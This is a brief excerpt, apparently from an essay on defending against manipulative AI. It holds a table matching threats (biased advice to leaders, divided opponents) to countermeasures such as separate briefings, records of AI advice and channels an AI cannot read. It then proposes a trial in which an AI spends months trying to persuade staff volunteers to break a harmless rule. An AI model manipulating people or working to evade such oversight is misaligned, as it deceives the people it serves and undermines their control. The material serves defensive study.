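| Advice to leaders | Rival sources of evidence, in a student experiment | Separate briefings, second votes and records of AI advice |
| Divided opponents | Private messages between potential victims, in student games | Treaties that punish desertion, and channels an AI can't read |

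Some of the proposals would be cheap to test. A company could have an AI spend several months trying to persuade staff volunteers to break a rule that is harmless to break, then compare teams that use wardens and separate briefings with teams that don't.
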